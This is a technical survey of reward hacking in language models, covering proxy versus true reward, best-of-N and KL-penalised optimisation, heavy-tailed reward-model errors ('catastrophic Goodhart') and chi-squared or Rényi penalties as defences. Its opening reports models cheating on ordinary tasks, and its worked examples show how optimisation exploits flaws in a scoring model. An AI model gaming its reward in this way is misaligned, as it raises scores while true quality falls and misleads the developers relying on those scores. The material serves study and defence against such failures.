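# Risk-sensitive and conservative objectives against reward hacking: when they help and when they fail

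## Proxy rewards, selection and the main kinds of caution

Reward hacking is a failure that arises when a system optimises an imperfect score. Developers rarely have a direct measure of what they want, such as a helpful answer or a steady grasp by a robot arm, so they write or train a scoring rule as a proxy and optimise the system against it. This improves the system up to a point. After that, the score may keep rising while quality stalls or falls, because the system has found outputs whose scores are too high. The general pattern is called Goodhart's law: a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it.

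Current models still have this problem. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one security startup's tests, showed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheating on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs. The worst model in the same test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%, according to *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网.

### Proxy reward and true reward

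The proxy reward is the score a system optimises, and the true reward is the quality that score stands for. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the difference between the two the proxy gap. They treat varied bad behaviours, such as padding answers or agreeing with whatever the user believes, as different ways of exploiting that gap. From here on, reward hacking means optimisation that raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls or does not rise with it.

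For language models, the proxy usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Once trained, it gives any new answer a single score. It inherits the gaps and biases of its training data, and its scores are least reliable for answers unlike any in that data, which are the answers that strong optimisation tends to find.

To study hacking, an experimenter needs some access to the true reward. In mathematics or programming, a correct answer or a passed test can provide it, and in robotics a simulator can report whether the task succeeded. Where neither is available, experimenters often use a stronger reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxies of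 between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. As they optimised answers against a proxy, the large model's score rose at first and later declined. The design is cheap and repeatable, but it measures how far a small model's judgments differ from a large model's, which may not match how far either model's judgments differ from people's.

### Searching for a high score and training towards it

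A policy is a model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs, given a prompt. The reference policy is the starting model. Researchers treat its outputs as ordinary and measure departures from it. There are two common ways to get higher-scoring outputs from it.

The simpler method searches over the model's outputs without changing the model. Best-of-N draws N outputs from the reference policy for one prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, where N is the sample budget. Soft best-of-N also draws N outputs but picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward). If three outputs have proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 1, their probabilities are about 9%, 24% and 67%. At λ = 0, each output is equally likely, and as λ grows, the rule approaches plain best-of-N.

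The other way is to train. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust the model's parameters to raise the average score, usually with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The usual penalty is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence): the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y of the new policy π, where π₀ is the reference policy. Training then aims to maximise

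average score under π − β × KL(π‖π₀),

with the number β setting the strength of the penalty. If training could reach the exact optimum, the result would be

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(score(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The reason fits in a line. The objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and this very distribution, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. So the ideal policy multiplies every reference probability by exp(score/β). With β = 0.5, one extra point of score makes an output about 7 times likelier relative to its rivals; with β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000.

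*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can sample from this distribution directly, because its normalizing constant requires summing over every possible continuation of the text. Training approximates the distribution with gradient steps, and soft best-of-N approximates it with N draws. The λ in soft best-of-N corresponds to 1/β.

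### Why the top of the score distribution matters most

Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-N to an auction in which each bidder estimates what an item is worth and the highest estimate wins. The winning estimate is more likely than the others to be too high, which economists call the winner's curse. In best-of-N, outputs take the place of bidders, and a larger N means more competition.

An output's quantile u is the share of the reference policy's outputs for that prompt that score lower, so u = 0.99 is the 99th percentile. A single random draw is equally likely to land at any quantile. The best of N draws lies below u only if all N do, which happens with probability u^N, so the best draw's quantile has density N u^(N−1). Its average is N/(N+1), or about 1/N below the top. At N = 64, the best draw lies above the 99th percentile with probability 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%.

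Now let Q(u) be the mean true reward of outputs at score quantile u. The expected true reward of best-of-N is the average of Q over the winner's quantile:

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, build their analysis on this identity, which they credit to earlier work. The identity depends only on the ranks of the scores, so squaring all the (positive) scores or stretching the scale near the top would not change which output wins.

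The identity also explains why ordinary checks on a reward model can miss the danger. A common check is pairwise accuracy, which is how often the model ranks the better of two outputs higher. Only about 2% of random pairs include an output from the top 1% of scores, so a reward model could get every such pair wrong and lose only about two percentage points of accuracy. Gui and colleagues show that if two curves Q agree everywhere except in the top fraction δ of scores, their best-of-N results can differ by at most N × δ times the range of the true reward. A fault in the top 1% has little effect on the result at N = 2 but can dominate it at N = 100.

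### An invented example of rise and fall

Suppose that true reward runs from 0 to 1 and that the reward model is informative almost everywhere, with Q(u) = 0.5 + 0.4u up to the 99th percentile. Outputs above that percentile exploit some flaw in the score and have Q(u) = 0.1. The formula gives these values.

| Sample budget N | Winner's average score quantile | Winners above the 99th percentile | Expected true reward |
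|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1% | 0.692 |
| 6 | 0.857 | 6% | 0.796 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 10% | 0.787 |
| 28 | 0.966 | 25% | 0.690 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 63% | 0.390 |
| 1000 | 0.999 | over 99.9% | 0.100 |

The proxy reward, in the second column, rises at every step. True reward peaks at N = 6, and from N = 28 on it is lower than for a single random draw. Yet the flaw lowers the average true reward of the reference policy's outputs only from 0.700 to 0.692.

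Expected true reward peaks at six draws because the expected loss from a seventh slightly exceeds the expected gain. The seventh draw may beat the current best within the sound part of the range, which adds about 0.0066 to the expected true reward. It may also be the first draw to land in the bad 1%, with probability 0.99^6 × 0.01, or about 0.94%. The best of six sound draws has an average true reward of about 0.84, so a fall to 0.1 loses about 0.74, for an expected loss of 0.0070. For small N, the expected loss per extra draw changes little, while the gain shrinks roughly as 1/N² because a better current best leaves less room for improvement.

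Training with a KL penalty has the same problem. Suppose scores are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, so that each score equals its quantile. As the penalty weakens, the expected true reward of the optimal policy for the penalized objective rises from 0.720 at β = 1 to about 0.789 at β = 0.14, then falls to 0.391 at β = 0.01, about as low as with a hundred draws.

Real curves need not drop as sharply as this one. Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) can decline only if Q decreases somewhere, so raising N won't lower V(N) if the reward model's higher-scoring outputs really are better.

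### Light and heavy error tails

Whether Q turns down can depend on how often the error, meaning the proxy reward minus the true reward, is very large. An error tail is light if the probability of an error above x falls off exponentially in x or faster, and heavy if it falls off more slowly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) formally defines a tail as heavy if e^(tx) times the probability of an error above x grows without limit for every positive t. With a tail of e^(−x), an error above 10 has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and an error above 20 about 1 in 485 million. With a tail of 1/x³, the probabilities are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 8,000.

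A very high score can come from a good output or a large positive error, and the tail of the error distribution determines which is more likely. Suppose half of all outputs are good (true reward 1) and half are bad (true reward 0), and the score adds an error that is independent of whether the output is good. The odds that an output with score s is good are then the error's density at s − 1 divided by its density at s.

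- If the error is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the odds at a score of 5 are about 90 to 1, and they keep improving as the score rises.
- If it is a Laplace error of scale 1, whose tail is exactly exponential, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 at every score above 1. More searching stops helping, but does no harm.
- If the density falls as 1/x⁴, a heavy tail, the odds are 2.4 to 1 at a score of 5 and only 1.08 to 1 at a score of 50. An extreme score then carries almost no information.

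Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding limits for any bounded true reward. In the heavy-tailed case, the true reward returns to its average under the reference policy.

In the simplest model of this kind, where true reward and error are independent and both Gaussian, true reward should keep rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues had already observed that it fell, and inferred that their reward models had errors of some other sort. Independence is the less plausible of the two assumptions. Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it, and the invented example above clearly does. Its true reward sinks to 0.1, far below the reference average, whereas independent errors of any of these three shapes would leave it at or above that average in the limit. True reward can end up below the average only if large errors tend to occur on bad outputs.

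The error tail is hard to observe because measuring it requires the true reward. Measuring the score tail, the shape of the proxy score distribution near its top, requires only the reward model and some samples. Kwa and colleagues found that score tails in open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails, and took that as a sign that the errors were light-tailed too. This is a reasonable guess, but we can't tell from the score distribution alone whether the highest-scoring outputs are good.

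### Four places to put the caution

Defences that leave the reward model unchanged but alter how a system responds to it fall into four groups, based on the setting a designer adjusts. That setting controls how far the policy can move from the reference policy, how sharply the system selects for high scores, how it treats uncertainty in the score, or how it treats the spread of outcomes. Some methods are borderline cases.

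Distance penalties assume that the reward model is most reliable for ordinary outputs. The KL penalty is standard, and the main alternative is the chi-squared divergence, which takes the ratio of new to reference probability for each output and averages its squared deviation from 1 over the reference policy's outputs. For best-of-N, the KL divergence from the reference policy is log N − (N−1)/N, a formula that Gao and colleagues use, and the density N u^(N−1) gives a chi-squared divergence of N²/(2N−1) − 1. Going from 64 draws to 1,000 raises the KL divergence from 3.2 to 5.9 and the chi-squared divergence from 31 to 499. A limit on chi-squared divergence is therefore much stricter on a policy that concentrates its probability on a few rare outputs. In the invented example, a KL limit of 1 would stop best-of-N at six draws, which happens to be the right number, but someone who saw only the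 proxy scores would have no reason to choose that limit.

The most direct adjustment is to make selection less sharp. A designer can draw fewer samples, or draw many and choose among them less greedily. In the example, with 100 draws, soft best-of-N with λ = 7 has an expected true reward of about 0.79, compared with 0.390 for plain best-of-N. Soft best-of-N approximates the ideal KL-penalised policy, so these methods are closely related to distance penalties.

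All the rules described so far multiply each output's reference probability by a factor that never falls as the score rises. They differ in how steeply the factor rises. In the invented example, no such rule can exceed 0.820, the result of picking at random from the top-scoring fifth of outputs. To do better, a method has to rank the outputs differently.

Defences based on uncertainty can change the ranking of outputs. Pessimism means replacing a score with a lower estimate where the evidence for it is weak. For example, a designer might train several reward models and lower the score where they disagree. If this correction moved the faulty top 1% in the example to the bottom of the ranking and left the rest in order, best-of-100 would reach an expected true reward of 0.892, above the ceiling for order-preserving rules. That is the most favourable case, because reward models trained on the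 same data may share a mistake, agree, and leave the faulty outputs on top. The correction can also penalise unusual but excellent outputs, which reduces true quality.

In the remaining family, where a policy's results vary, the designer replaces the mean as the objective with a measure of the bad cases, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR, the average over a given fraction of the worst outcomes), or subtracts a penalty for variance from the mean. Whether this helps against hacking depends on which outcomes the measure includes. The hacked outputs in the example get the highest proxy scores, so a bad-case measure of that score would not penalise them. To be penalised, they must score badly somewhere, perhaps under a second reward model or in some simulated variants of the environment.

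### Measuring whether a defence works

Experiments mostly report one or more of three quantities, and the choice can decide which method looks best.

Peak true reward is the highest true reward a method reaches across all its settings. Gao and colleagues could predict it for best-of-N from a fitted curve. True reward followed d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the constants a and b depend on the reward model, so the peak is a²/(4b), at d = a/(2b). They chose the formula using values of N up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000. The peak shows what a method can achieve when someone tunes it using the true reward. That is a generous condition, because someone with plentiful access to the true reward would have less need of a proxy.

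True reward at the largest budget shows how a method performs when nobody tunes it. Gui and colleagues report how far true reward falls from its peak to this endpoint. A small drop is weak evidence of robustness unless the peak is also high, because an overly cautious method that never moves far from the reference policy will have a small drop too.

A defence's gain over doing nothing can be measured against either optimising the proxy without a defence or leaving the reference policy unchanged. In the invented example, soft best-of-N with 100 draws gains 0.40 over plain best-of-100 but only about 0.10 over a single draw from the reference policy. It also scores slightly below plain best-of-6, which needs a sixteenth of the computation. A defence can therefore show a large gain simply because the experimenter optimised the undefended system far past its peak.

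All three quantities depend on how far the experiment went. An experimenter who stopped at six draws in the example would have seen steady improvement and no hacking.

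## The KL penalty against a learned reward model

The KL penalty is the usual safeguard when training against a reward model. It is based on the assumption that the reward model's scores are most reliable near the reference policy. Experiments since 2022 confirm that distance from the reference policy matters, but they give much less evidence that the penalty itself helps. A theorem from 2024 also describes reward-model errors that a policy could exploit heavily while staying very close to the reference policy.

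### True reward at growing distances

Most later work starts from an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Their main policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that answered written instructions. They optimised its answers against smaller proxy reward models, using either best-of-N or PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), and plotted the gold model's score against the KL divergence from the reference policy.

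For best-of-N, the formula log N − (N−1)/N gives that divergence, so nobody has to estimate it. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the formula by averaging log(N u^(N−1)) over the score quantile u of the winning output. The formula overstates the divergence when the reference policy often produces the same output. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the divergence is at most the average of log((1 − (1−p)^N)/p), where p is the reference probability of the chosen output. For a policy with only two answers, each with probability 0.5, this bound is 0.69 nats at N = 64 (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), while the usual formula gives 3.2. The overstatement mostly disappears for long answers, because any exact text is very unlikely.

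For reinforcement learning, a different curve fitted best:

true reward = d(a − b log d),

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants to be fitted. Best-of-N had followed d(a − bd). The new curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and then falls more gradually. It returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-N. It can't be right very close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite.

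Reinforcement learning also moves much further from the initial policy than best-of-N does. In the PPO runs, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. For best-of-N it grows only with log N, so even 60,000 draws reach only 10 nats. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a small model with PPO and no KL penalty, and its true reward peaked at about 27 nats. Best-of-N would need nearly two trillion draws to go that far. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. The curves looked much more alike when they plotted true reward against proxy reward instead, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

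In the reinforcement learning fits, the coefficient a stayed about the same for all proxy sizes, while b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so true reward peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. More training data also helped, but only above roughly 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

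Later work has repeatedly found the same rise and fall in true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the true reward, the reinforcement learning curve fit the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how far a policy can usefully diverge given a fixed amount of preference data. They assume that true rewards are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. A policy at KL divergence K can then gain at most σ√(2K), regardless of its data. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and the best of 2M Gaussian draws lies only about σ√(2 log 2M)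 above the mean. The useful KL budget therefore grows only with log M. Even if every comparison were relevant to every prompt, 300,000 of them would support only about 13 nats.

The experiments also show this slow growth. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, peak true reward increased linearly with √(log M), which grows by only 40% over that range. The fit was about equally good for best-of-N and for a close approximation to the ideal KL-penalised policy. The exact form is less certain, since log M fitted almost as well. The theory doesn't account for the fall in true reward after the peak. It assumes the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, so extra KL distance doesn't raise true reward but doesn't lower it either, whereas actual reward models make systematic mistakes.

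### What the penalty itself contributes

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in all but one group of their reinforcement learning runs. In that group they varied its strength and found that true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made a run settle at an earlier point on the same curve of true reward against distance, an effect they compare to early stopping.

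The penalty raised the proxy reward at any given KL divergence. This is expected because, among all policies at a given divergence, the one that multiplies reference probabilities by exp(score/β) has the highest mean proxy reward, and the penalty pushes training towards it. But the true reward did not rise with the proxy reward, so the gap between the two widened.

Early stopping can still help a lot, because stopping near the peak in true reward avoids the decline that follows. The peak is hard to find, but a developer who can measure true reward well enough to choose β could use the same measurements to decide when to stop an unpenalised run.

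There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Gao and colleagues saw signs that it was sensitive to training settings, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO also discourages large steps away from a recent version of the policy, so even the runs with no KL penalty were somewhat restrained. Gao and colleagues could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

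The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says instead that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, though training may take longer to reach that distance. If so, runs with different penalties should produce different curves, but they did not in Gao's experiment.

Evidence from changes to the reference policy lies in between. Suppose a developer trains to the optimum from a reference policy π₀, makes the result the new reference policy and trains again with the same β. Up to a constant, the first round gives π₀ × exp(score/β) and the second gives π₀ × exp(2 × score/β), which is also the optimum for π₀ with the penalty halved. If only the final optimum mattered, resetting the reference policy and weakening the penalty would be interchangeable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*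 (2026) compared them and found that resets gave the better trade-off between true reward and distance. Its explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable. Training rarely reaches the exact optimum, so the path it takes can matter, and a KL penalty may then do more than stop training early.

KL distance may also be the wrong thing to limit. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tried several penalty strengths and found that true reward rose consistently only close to the starting policy. Some outputs at a short KL distance are unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and some at a long distance are familiar. The paper's alternative, BSPO, discourages the unfamiliar outputs directly, and in those experiments it avoided over-optimisation at larger distances. But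 BSPO did worse than plain PPO in the benchmark by Wang, Liu and Blanchet, where its true reward peaked at 0.96 above the starting policy, compared with 1.20 for PPO. The policy there had only half a billion parameters, so this result is not enough to dismiss the method. Limiting KL distance could also be a mistake even if BSPO is a weak alternative.

A KL penalty always limits how far the policy moves, but it leaves the proxy's errors in place. Wang, Liu and Blanchet describe it as a last resort for this reason, and point out that some developers who train on automatically checked answers now omit it.

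Fresh preference data can correct some of the errors. If developers retrain the reward model k times on the way to a distance d, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra true reward of b × d × log k, assuming that a and b stay constant and the distances from each round add up to d. Because of the logarithm, going from three rounds to nine would help only as much as going from one to three. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later simulated such rounds with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

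### A huge score at almost no distance

Kwa and colleagues showed that when scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can do much damage while staying close to the reference policy. The reasoning so far assumes that it has to move further away first.

Suppose that the reference policy's scores exceed t with probability t^−3, for every t above 1. Outputs that score above a million then have a total probability of 10^−18. Let a new policy raise that total to 0.001 and otherwise behave like the reference policy. The expected score rises by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. (The true figure is about 1,500, because scores above t average 1.5t.) The KL divergence is

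0.001 × log(0.001/10^−18) + 0.999 × log(0.999/(1 − 10^−18)) ≈ 0.0345 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.034 nats.

The new policy has a smaller KL divergence from the reference policy than best-of-two sampling, which has a divergence of 0.19 nats. Even with β = 1,000, which would normally prevent the policy from changing, the penalty subtracts only 34 points from the score. By contrast, the new policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is about 10^12.

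With a higher threshold, the move requires even less KL divergence. In each row of the table, a probability of 1,000/t is moved above the threshold t, which keeps the gain at 1,000 or more. The last column shows the KL divergence if the scores instead have an exponential tail, exceeding t with probability e^−t.

| Threshold t | Probability moved above t | KL cost, tail t^−3 | KL cost, tail e^−t |
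|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 2.4 | about 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.29 | about 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.034 | about 1,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00005 | about 1,000 |

The KL divergence is roughly the probability moved, 1,000/t, times the log of one over the reference probability. For the power law, that log is 3 log t, which grows much more slowly than t, so the divergence falls toward zero as the threshold t rises. For the exponential tail, the log is t, so the divergence is about 1,000 at every threshold.

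A cleverer policy could not get around this. For any λ > 0, an inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan gives

expected score under π ≤ (KL(π‖π₀) + log E₀[exp(λ × score)]) / λ,

where E₀ is the average over the reference policy's outputs. For the exponential tail, that average is 1/(1−λ) when λ is below 1. With the best choice of λ, a budget of 0.034 nats can raise the expected score from 1 to 1.28 at most, and a gain of 1,000 requires at least 993 nats. For the power law, the average is infinite for every λ, so the inequality sets no limit at all.

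Wang, Liu and Blanchet apply the same inequality to the size of the reward model's error. If the error has a light enough tail under the reference policy, a small KL divergence also keeps the average error small under the new policy.

### From high scores to true reward

Kwa and colleagues prove the general version: for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first. Their proof uses the construction in the table and lets the threshold go to infinity. For a light-tailed distribution, bounding the KL divergence also bounds the mean, and the mean returns to its original value as the divergence goes to zero.

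The result carries over to language models because they generate text one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of finished texts therefore corresponds to some set of next-token probabilities. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, and the error is heavy-tailed while the true reward is light-tailed, some policies have enormous proxy reward at almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, yet their true reward is no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. It does not require the error to be independent of the true reward.

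Their reassuring theorem does. If error and true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Independence matters because the optimal policy's weighting splits into two factors:

exp((true reward + error)/β) = exp(true reward/β) × exp(error/β).

When the two parts are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of true reward, which shifts upwards as if there were no error, but when they are dependent, it can pull the policy towards bad outputs. The theorem also requires tails somewhat lighter than exponential. With an exactly exponential tail, the penalised objective has no maximum once β is small enough, so no optimal policy exists.

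The same division appears without a KL penalty, when a system accepts only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold and the threshold keeps rising. If the error is independent of the true reward and its tail is lighter than exponential, the average true reward of accepted outputs grows without limit. If the error is instead heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true reward, that average falls back to the reference average under mild extra conditions.

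These theorems show that bad policies exist, but training might never find them. In the example above, a run that sampled a billion outputs would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of producing even one that scored above a million. A reader commenting on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier blog post on the result, made the related objection that a model could learn such a policy by trial and error only if it produced some of the extreme outputs during training, and that scores that large would be easy to spot as outliers. The reply conceded this for present methods but said the main worry was future training that optimises better and is harder to inspect.

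The objection seems right for a jump straight to the extreme tail. It is weaker if scores rise gradually on the way there, since ordinary training could then move towards higher scores without any single output standing out.

### The tails of real reward models

To see whether reward models have such tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, Starling 7B-alpha and a small model derived from Pythia 1.4B. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B-chat, a more realistic reference policy. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and computed the Hill estimator, a statistic that should stabilize if the tail follows a power law.

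Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked close to normal, and the Hill estimator did not stabilize. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens also looked normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavier tail.

Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. After 1,000 iterations, the best sequence scored about 2.6 points above Llama's average, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain 0.026 points and have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama. With the same divergence, a policy could output only the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary texts and gain far more. At least for this sequence, the low-KL strategy in the example above was not available.

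"Consistent with light tails" is a fairly limited finding, however. A sample of 16,000 would probably reveal a power law that ran through the whole distribution, but it would probably miss a rare kind of output with its own extreme scores. If such outputs made up one in a million, the chance of drawing any would be 1.6%. The search partly addressed this gap, but it could try only a tiny fraction of the possible token sequences.

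The measurements also cover only the proxy score, not the error. The score could in principle be light-tailed even when the error is heavy-tailed, if a heavy-tailed true reward cancels the error out. Kwa and colleagues think this is unlikely, and it is hard to think of a natural example.

Independence is the bigger gap, because no measurement of score tails can establish it. Even errors that average zero at every level of true reward are not enough. Suppose true reward is normal with standard deviation 1, and the score has normal error with standard deviation 2, but only for outputs whose true reward lies between −1 and 1. All other outputs get exactly the right score. Every tail here is light. Yet the very highest scores come almost entirely from the noisy middling outputs, so true reward stops improving instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues, who devised the example, give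 its limit as 0. It should be 1, because outputs at the top of the noisy range need the least luck to reach a high score.)

They also favor dependence as the explanation for the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. They allow that the open models might have heavy tails that a better search would find, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones. The published curves are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

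Capping the score would rule out catastrophic Goodhart, since moving a probability of 0.001 onto outputs with a maximum score of 10 adds almost nothing to the expected score. It does not prevent ordinary reward hacking, which can occur with scores between 0 and 1. A cap can also distort the objective. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, which would have no incentive to account for the rare huge gains and losses that dominate financial returns.

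*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirms that a KL limit can fail and replaces it with a limit on Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the probability ratio rather than its logarithm. Small increases in the probability of very rare outputs then raise the divergence sharply. At order 2, the Rényi divergence is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. The paper proves that the expected reward stays finite for tails that fall off like exp(−x^θ), including heavy ones with θ below 1, but this class excludes power laws such as t^−3. In experiments with deliberately heavy-tailed rewards, or with chosen tokens used to attack the reward model, stronger versions of the penalty kept proxy and true reward closer together than KL did.

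## The chi-squared penalty and pessimistic sampling

A chi-squared penalty is stricter than the KL penalty on policies that favour a few rare outputs. It is also tied to how wrong the reward model is about ordinary outputs, which a developer has some hope of measuring.

### From ordinary errors to errors under optimisation

Let w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) be the probability ratio for output y, and let e(y) be its proxy reward minus its true reward. The mean error under the new policy equals the mean of w × e under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean of a product is never more than the product of the two root-mean-square (RMS) values. Since w averages 1 under the reference policy, its mean square is 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. This gives

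mean error under π ≤ RMS error under π₀ × √(1 + χ²).

Suppose a reward model is exactly right about 99% of outputs and overrates the other 1% by one point. Its RMS error is then 0.1. For best-of-100, 1 + χ² is about 50, so the mean error is at most 0.71. If the overrated outputs also have the highest scores, best-of-100 picks one of them 63% of the time, for a mean error of 0.63, which is close to the bound.

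A constant error does no harm, and subtracting averages before applying the inequality removes it from the bound. The change in mean error is then at most the error's standard deviation times √χ². The same bound applies to the score itself, including in the heavy-tailed example from the previous section, where a policy gained about 1,500 points with a KL divergence of only 0.034 but a chi-squared divergence of about 10^12. The reference policy's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.87, so a chi-squared limit of 0.034 would have allowed a gain of at most 0.16 points. Any policy that gains 1,000 points there must have a chi-squared divergence of at least 1.3 million.

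Raising the threshold no longer helps the policy avoid the penalty either. Moving a probability of 1,000/t above a threshold t adds about 1,000,000 × t to the chi-squared divergence, whereas the KL divergence fell towards zero as t rose. Even with β = 10⁻⁸, a chi-squared penalty would subtract 10,000 points from the policy that gained 1,500.

### When the error has infinite variance

The bound is useless if the RMS error is infinite. Suppose that scores exceed t with probability t^−1.5. Their mean is 3, but their variance is infinite. The same move now produces a chi-squared divergence of 1,000,000/√t, which is 1 at t = 10^12 and 0.001 at t = 10^18. A policy can again gain 1,000 points while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. If the gain is all error, the true reward need not improve. This happens for every power-law tail with an exponent of 2 or less.

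A higher-order Rényi limit, like the one Zhang and colleagues propose, can still work there. Their formula for the best policy under a limit of order α requires the score raised to the power α/(α−1) to have a finite mean. That power is 2 at order 2 but only 4/3 at order 4, so a limit of order 4 would work for the tail t^−1.5. By Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, the same condition keeps the possible gain finite.

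The Rényi divergence of order 2 is a logarithm, so it is only about 28 for the policy that gained 1,500 points. A hard limit on this divergence would rule that policy out, but a penalty with β = 1 would not.

Zhang and colleagues used the penalty form in their experiments with heavy-tailed rewards, with β = 1 throughout. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but usually levelled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. Rényi divergence never falls as the order increases, so at a fixed β the higher-order penalties were also stronger. Some of the improvement may have come from this extra strength, and a larger β would have strengthened the KL penalty too.

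### Training with a chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, a paper first circulated in 2024, brought this penalty to preference training. The basic objective is to maximise

average score under π − (β/2) × χ².

Huang, Zhan and colleagues include a factor of one half in their definition of chi-squared divergence, although one of their equations uses the same symbol without it. Zhang and colleagues leave it out, as the definition here does. Copying a value of β from one paper to another may therefore double or halve the penalty.

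Raising w slightly for one output gains its score and costs β(w − 1). At the optimum this trade must be equally good for every output that the policy still uses, so score − βw is the same constant λ for all of them, and

w(y) = max(0, (score(y) − λ)/β),

with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The weights grow linearly above a threshold, where a KL penalty makes them grow exponentially. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, no output can become more than 11 times as likely as before, compared with about 22,000 times under a KL penalty.

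The error bound then limits how much true reward this policy can lose relative to any other policy one might have wanted, which I will call the target. Let ε be the RMS error under the reference policy, C the value of 1 + χ² for the target and Ĉ the value for the trained policy. The trained policy's penalised score is at least as high as the target's. Applying the error bound to both policies gives

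loss ≤ ε√C + βC/2 + (ε√Ĉ − βĈ/2).

Only the bracket depends on the trained policy, and it is at most ε²/(2β) because the penalty grows faster with Ĉ than the possible error does. With β = ε/√C, the whole loss is at most 2ε√C. A KL penalty does not cancel the error in this way, because Ĉ can be very large even when the KL divergence is very small.

C measures coverage, or how readily the reference policy already produces the target's outputs. If a quarter of the reference policy's answers are correct and the target picks evenly among those, C is 4. C is very high when the target relies on good outputs that the reference policy almost never produces, and the guarantee then gives little assurance of reaching them.

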